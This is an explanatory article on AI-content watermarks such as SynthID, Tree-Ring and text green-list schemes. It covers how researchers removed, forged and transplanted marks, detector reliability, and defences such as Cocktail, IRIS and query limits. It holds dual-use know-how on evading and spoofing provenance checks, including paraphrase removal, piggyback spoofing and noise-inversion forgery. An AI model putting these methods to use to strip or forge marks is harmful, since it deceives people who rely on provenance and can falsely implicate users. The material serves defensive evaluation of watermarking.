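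Each of these forensic detectors had trained on thousands of examples from the method it was looking for, and the study doesn't show how well they would recognise a new method. Ordinary sharing can also weaken the traces. JPEG compression cut detection of one method to 70%. The detectors also flagged between 0.4% and 4% of images that had gone through lighter, harmless AI processing, so a trace doesn't prove that anyone removed a watermark.

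Attackers can also adapt to forensic detectors. Goonatilake and Ateniese adjusted one removal method's outputs until 99.97% of them evaded the existing detector, but a newly trained detector separated them perfectly from clean images. The researchers also proved that an idealised remover could leave no trace by keeping a picture's content and redrawing its fine detail exactly as it would occur in unmarked images, though no remover they tested came close to doing this.

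### How secure is SynthID?

Gowal and colleagues aimed only to make attacks difficult because they consider perfect security impossible. SynthID-Image is a post-hoc watermark that must stay invisible, so the theory of regeneration attacks applies to it. Google's published transformation tests didn't include regeneration, so they provide little evidence of how well the watermark resists it.

In April 2026 a software developer announced that they had reverse-engineered SynthID and could strip its marks. Weatherbed (2026), in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, reported for The Verge that Google denied the claim. The developer conceded that the tool did not delete the mark, and Weatherbed had not tested the tool. According to AI Directory's *Developer claims Google SynthID watermark can be copied or weakened*, Google's spokesperson said it was wrong that the tool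 could "systematically remove SynthID watermarks", which does not rule out that it works on some images. The episode is therefore weak evidence either way about whether SynthID is secure.

An August 2026 academic study reported evading SynthID on all 20 images it tested, as checked through Google's Gemini chatbot. If those images were a random sample of a larger group, the success rate for that group would be above about 86%, with 95% confidence. The result shows that evasion can work often, but 20 images are too few to distinguish a 90% success rate from 99.9%, and they don't show how well evasion works on other kinds of images.

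Reading detector results through a chatbot adds another uncertainty. *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (Lead Stories, July 2026) reported that Gemini repeated the first file's result for every later file in the same conversation. A researcher who tested 20 images in one chat could therefore have counted one successful evasion 20 times. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. Anyone testing this way should still start a new chat for each image and include some images known to carry the watermark.

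### Removing watermarks from text

Google DeepMind explains that a language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a single character) at a time. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. In a common kind of watermark, the software uses a secret key to mark part of the vocabulary as "green" at each step and makes those tokens slightly more likely. The detector uses the key to count the green tokens.

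Paraphrasing removes the mark because the signal lies in the choice of words, not their meaning. A person or model rewording the text doesn't know the key, so the new words are green only by chance. In many schemes the green list depends on the preceding words, so replacing one word can also spoil the evidence from the next.

Length helps because a small surplus of green tokens becomes harder to explain by chance as the text grows. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. For a text of n tokens, of which a share p is green, the detector can compute:

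z = 2(p − 0.5)√n

A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a z of about 3.1. If 60% of the tokens are green, z is 2 after 100 tokens and 4 after 400. If paraphrasing cuts the share to 55%, z after 400 tokens drops to 2, and the text would need about 950 tokens to reach the threshold. This fits NIST's finding that paraphrasing in practical settings did little to hide longer texts from detection. Zhang and colleagues also say paraphrasing has mixed success, because it often leaves some phrases intact or makes the text worse.

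Their own attack has to preserve only the quality of the text, not its meaning. They tried it on three text watermarks applied to Llama 2, a language model from Meta. Average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7, all below the 1.645 needed for detection even at a 5% false positive rate. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the original texts only slightly, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. Those scores cover only the texts on which the attack succeeded.

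SynthID-Text, Google's text watermark, chooses each token through a tournament in which candidates compete over several rounds, or layers, and a secret key influences which ones win. One detection method averages the winners' scores over all tokens and layers. *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, ICLR 2026) proves that this average is inherently vulnerable to added layers. A likely reason is that each round leaves less variety among the remaining candidates, so later rounds carry less signal but still count equally in the average. The researchers also built an attack that exploits this weakness without inside access, and they report that it breaks the system completely. Their proof covers only the plain average, so a detector that gave later layers less weight would need a separate analysis.

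## Can a watermark be forged, and how far can a detector be trusted?

Forgers try to make a detector find a company's watermark on content that the company's system never produced. A forged mark can discredit a real photograph, because anyone embarrassed by the picture can cite the mark as evidence that it is AI-made. It can also make hateful material appear to come from a company's model, or from an individual customer if the watermark's payload identifies one.

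### Small changes to genuine text

In the simplest forgery, the forger changes a few words in watermarked text and relies on the watermark being robust enough to remain detectable. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this piggyback spoofing in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*.

Suppose a chatbot writes a 40-token sentence that includes the words "this drug is safe for children", and 32 of the tokens are green. The formula from the previous section gives z = 2(0.8 − 0.5)√40 = 3.8, which is above the threshold of 3.1 for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Someone then inserts "not" before "safe". At worst, the new token is red and turns the next token from green to red. That leaves 31 green tokens out of 41, so z falls to 3.3, which is still above the threshold. The detector therefore still attributes the sentence to the chatbot, although it now means the opposite.

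Pang and colleagues did this at scale by having GPT-4 change fewer than three words at a time in watermarked text from Llama 2. About 94% of the altered texts still scored above the detection threshold. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning. In one example, the edits made Alan Turing an American born in 1950, and the text's score did not change.

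A single signal can't both survive edits and reveal them, so *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Cocktail, a method that puts two signals into every token. An edit disturbs the robust signal only briefly, because that signal depends on just one preceding token, but it disturbs the fragile signal from that point on, because that one depends on everything written so far. The detector reports the text as intact if it finds both signals and as tampered with if it finds only the robust one.

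With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of intact texts, Cocktail detected between 89.5% and 100% of altered ones. No single-signal watermark in the comparison detected more than 23.1%, and SynthID's text method detected at most 13%. Cocktail is less reliable near the end of a text, because a "not" added among the last few words has almost nothing after it to disturb. The team left that case to future work. A "tampered" verdict also doesn't distinguish a reversed medical claim from a corrected typo.

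Forging a mark on new text is harder, because the forger first has to learn which words the watermark favours. In Pang and colleagues' tests, an attacker who had collected 2.2 million tokens succeeded 91% of the time if the company used one secret key, but only 13% of the time if it switched between three. With more than seven keys, forgery almost never worked. But switching keys makes the watermark easier to remove, because an attacker can ask the same question repeatedly and average out the watermark. Removal succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and over 97% of the time with more than seven.

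### Copying a mark into another image

Tree-Ring's detector runs a diffusion model backwards to recover the marked starting noise, and an attacker can do the same with a different model. From one marked image, they can estimate the starting noise, including the hidden pattern, without knowing what the pattern looks like. They can then use that noise to generate a new picture from any prompt, and the new picture will carry the mark. They can also alter an existing photograph slightly until running the model backwards on it gives similar noise.

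*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests both approaches against four image generators. The attacker always uses the same older, freely available model. The table shows the share of forgeries the detector accepted, at a false positive rate of one in a million for Gaussian Shading and 1% for Tree-Ring.

| Generator under attack | Gaussian Shading, new picture | Gaussian Shading, altered photograph | Tree-Ring, new picture | Tree-Ring, altered photograph |
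|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close relative of the attacker's model | 98% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| SDXL | 99.5% | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| PixArt-Σ | 93% | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| FLUX.1 | 66% | 95% | 13% | 23% |

The Gaussian Shading forgeries also implicated the user whose image the attacker had copied. Detectors picked out that user from a pool of 100,000 exactly as often as they detected a watermark at all. The altered photographs usually kept their overall content, but the process shifted edges and could distort small faces and text.

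Raising the detection threshold enough to reject the forgeries would also mean rejecting genuine watermarked images that had gone through ordinary noise or compression, because the two groups scored about the same.

FLUX.1 resisted best, and its architecture differs most from the attacker's model. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, explain why such a mismatch matters. Let D be the average squared error in the attacker's estimate of the starting noise, and R the amount of information the attacker can extract about it. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that:

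D ≥ D₀ + σ² · 2^(−2(R − I))

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, I is the information lost to the mismatch, and D₀ is an error caused by the mismatch itself. Extracting more information shrinks the second term, but D₀ remains no matter how much computing power the attacker has.

A permanent error doesn't always stop the forgery. Lee and colleagues altered photographs to imitate six watermarks. When the attacker had the same model as the provider, all six detectors accepted every forgery. When the provider used Stable Diffusion 3 and the attacker used an older model, three of the detectors accepted between 0% and 4% of the forgeries, but Tree-Ring's accepted 63% and Gaussian Shading's accepted 94%.

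The attacker's noise estimate in the Gaussian Shading case was poor, with an average squared error of about 1.5, compared with about 2 for two unrelated noise grids. The detector could still read the message, probably because it combines evidence from many noise values, which also helps it cope with compression. A better attacking model can help the attacker further. When the attacker used Stable Diffusion 3 and the provider used an older model, 97% of new Tree-Ring forgeries and 99% of new Gaussian Shading forgeries passed.

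The same error can reveal a forgery. Lee and colleagues compare the noise recovered from an image with the original marked noise and look for a systematic shift in direction. In most tests on newly generated forgeries, this check ranked a genuine image above a forged one more than 99% of the time if the models differed, and about 92% to 98% of the time if they were the same. Heavy noise on a genuine image can make it harder to distinguish from a forgery.

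### Tying the mark to the picture

These forgeries work because the mark does not depend on the image that carries it. Several newer methods derive part of the mark from what the image shows, so a mark copied to a different image does not match it.

*SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds such a link to existing watermarks. The provider generates a spare picture from the user's prompt, and a private neural network turns its content into a string of bits. Those bits determine which values in the marked starting noise change sign. The detector computes the bits again from the image it is checking and uses them to reverse the sign changes. If the image's content differs from the spare picture's, the detector flips the wrong values and scrambles the mark.

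With SemBind, detectors for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading accepted at most 10% of altered photographs, down from nearly 100%. Detectors for two other watermarks still accepted 25% to 59% of the strongest forgeries when the attacker had the provider's own model, but at most 13% when the attacker had a different one. Newly generated pictures were harder to stop, and 60% of the Gaussian Shading forgeries still passed with one set of prompts, compared with 6% with another.

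Ordinary edits only slightly reduced detection with SemBind when the underlying watermark was strong. Average detection fell by about half a percentage point or less for Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, and by about three to six points for the other two watermarks. The tests covered compression, blur, noise, brightness and resizing, but not cropping or rotation.

*IRIS* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the delivered picture instead of a spare one. The software finishes the image, reduces its content to a 24-bit code, and combines the code with a secret key to produce a ring pattern for that image alone. It then goes back to the last few generation steps and faintly blends in the ring. The detector recomputes the code from the image and checks for the matching ring. Changing even one bit of the code produces an unrelated ring.

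IRIS accepted 1% of forgeries from each of two attacks, the same rate at which it wrongly accepted images with no mark. An earlier method that tied its mark to a caption accepted 70% of newly generated forgeries in the same tests, because very different pictures can share a caption.

All methods of this kind face a conflict, because the code has to stay the same when someone compresses a picture but change when someone swaps a face in it. IRIS blurs and compresses every image heavily before reading the code, which hides the effects of ordinary processing, and the detector also tries similar codes. Detection stayed at 96% under fairly strong JPEG compression and above 90% under moderate blur, noise, brightness changes and cropping. Stronger edits changed the code too much for the detector to match. When the team replaced 10% of the picture, IRIS rejected more than half of the results but not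 all, and a face in a group photograph can take up much less of the picture than that.

CSGuard ties the mark to a secret matrix rather than to the content, although it is sometimes grouped with these methods. According to *CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the software keeps certain combinations of the image's internal values fixed during the later stages of generation, and the detector imposes the same constraint when it runs the model backwards. An attacker without the matrix recovers a distorted version of the starting noise.

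CSGuard recognised every unedited marked image and reduced successful forgeries from 100% to 28.12%. The published rates are all close to multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test of only 32 images. If so, nine forgeries succeeded, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 45%. Blur did not reduce detection, and detection stayed above 80% under median filtering and contrast changes, but extreme cropping, noise and brightness changes reduced it more. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that CSGuard remains vulnerable to an attacker who has the provider's exact model. Because the matrix does not depend on the image's content, it can't reveal that someone has altered part of a genuinely marked picture.

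SynthID's encoder takes the finished image as input, so its mark can vary with the content. A forger therefore can't assume that a pattern copied from one picture will work on another. This is a weaker safeguard than using a detector that computes which mark a picture should have. SynthID's training objective has no separate penalty for accepting a transplanted mark. Gowal and colleagues treat forgery as a separate security problem that generally requires a detector able to withstand deliberately crafted inputs.

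A provider could also keep a database of its past outputs and accept a marked image only if it matches one of them. A real photograph with a forged mark would then fail, because the provider never generated it. Some 2026 systems keep smaller records, such as the prompt or a compressed internal version of each image. But Lee and colleagues consider it unfeasible to store the original generative features of every image at large scale, and a database of users' pictures is a privacy risk. The provider also has to set how much an image may differ from the stored copy, which brings back the conflict between tolerating edits and detecting changes in meaning.

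### Who should be able to run the detector?

Open access to a detector lets people check suspicious material without asking the company that made it. Snopes, for example, could check the fake hospital picture of Mitch McConnell for a watermark itself. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) called the case "an unusual real-world demonstration" of such signals.

Attackers can use the same access to test their forgeries. Pang and colleagues simulated an attacker who writes text with an ordinary local model and repeatedly queries a public detector, favouring words that raise the detector's score. The forgeries passed as watermarked 98% of the time for two watermarks and 85% of the time for a third. They took about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for a 200-token text.

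Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries per second. That alone may not help much, since 600 queries at one per second would take only ten minutes. Daily limits would slow attackers more, as long as they can't open new accounts, which is why Pang and colleagues recommend identity checks.

Query limits also matter for watermarks tied to content. The IRIS team assumed that attackers never see the detector's verdicts. An attacker who did see them could transplant the ring from a marked image into unrelated pictures until one passed. The detector tries about 2,400 of the nearly 17 million possible codes for each image, so if codes were evenly spread, about one unrelated picture in 7,000 would be close enough to the marked image to pass. With a limit of ten queries a day, finding one would take about two years on average.

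Pang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the detector's score. They derived the noise from the text and a secret key, so an attacker could not average it away by submitting the same text repeatedly. The success rate of forgery fell to 0%, while the detector's accuracy dropped only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The defence worked less well against removal, and a forger willing to make many more queries might still get around it.

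None of this suits a social media platform that needs millions of queries a day to check every upload. NIST described this gap between public and private watermarks, and most companies have dealt with it by deciding whom to trust. In October 2025 Google offered its verification service only to selected testers. It also let people check images through its Gemini chatbot, and on 7 October 2026 it opened a dedicated website, SynthID Detector, to the public.

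The website covers only Google and its three partners, so a file in which it finds no watermark may still come from another company's generator. The file may also come from a covered generator if someone removed the watermark.

### How much does a positive result prove?

Even without forgery, the reliability of a positive result depends on what share of the files being checked carry a mark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an illustrative figure and not one Google has published for its detector, a million unmarked images would produce 1,000 false alarms. If the collection also contained 1,000 marked images and the detector found 990 of them, about half of its alarms would be false. If half of a million images were marked instead, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be false.

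A chatbot between the user and the detector adds another source of error. In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a picture of someone crying that the White House had posted on X. Gemini first said forensic markers showed that someone had manipulated the image with Google's AI tools. In the third test, it said the image was not made with Google's AI.

The contradiction doesn't show whether the detector or the chatbot failed. According to Google's announcement, quoted by Gizmodo, Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. Lead Stories later found Gemini repeating one file's result for the next, suspected the chatbot integration, and pointed out that OpenAI had released its checker as a standalone tool. SynthID Detector should avoid this problem, since it doesn't depend on an earlier conversation.

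In October 2026 the British fact-checker Full Fact reported that Google's detector had flagged five politicians' images, although the people who posted them denied using AI. At an illustrative false-positive rate of 0.1%, five chance errors are about what you would expect among 5,000 unmarked photographs, but they would be very surprising among 50.

A detector can also correctly find a watermark in a picture of a real scene. If someone uses an AI tool to sharpen a real photograph or remove a passer-by, the tool may add a genuine watermark to the result. That watermark doesn't show that the whole scene was invented. Someone who posts the picture as real may not know about the edit, or may not think of it as using AI. In a false detection, by contrast, the file has no watermark at all. To tell these cases apart, a fact-checker needs the original camera file or another photograph of the same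 event.
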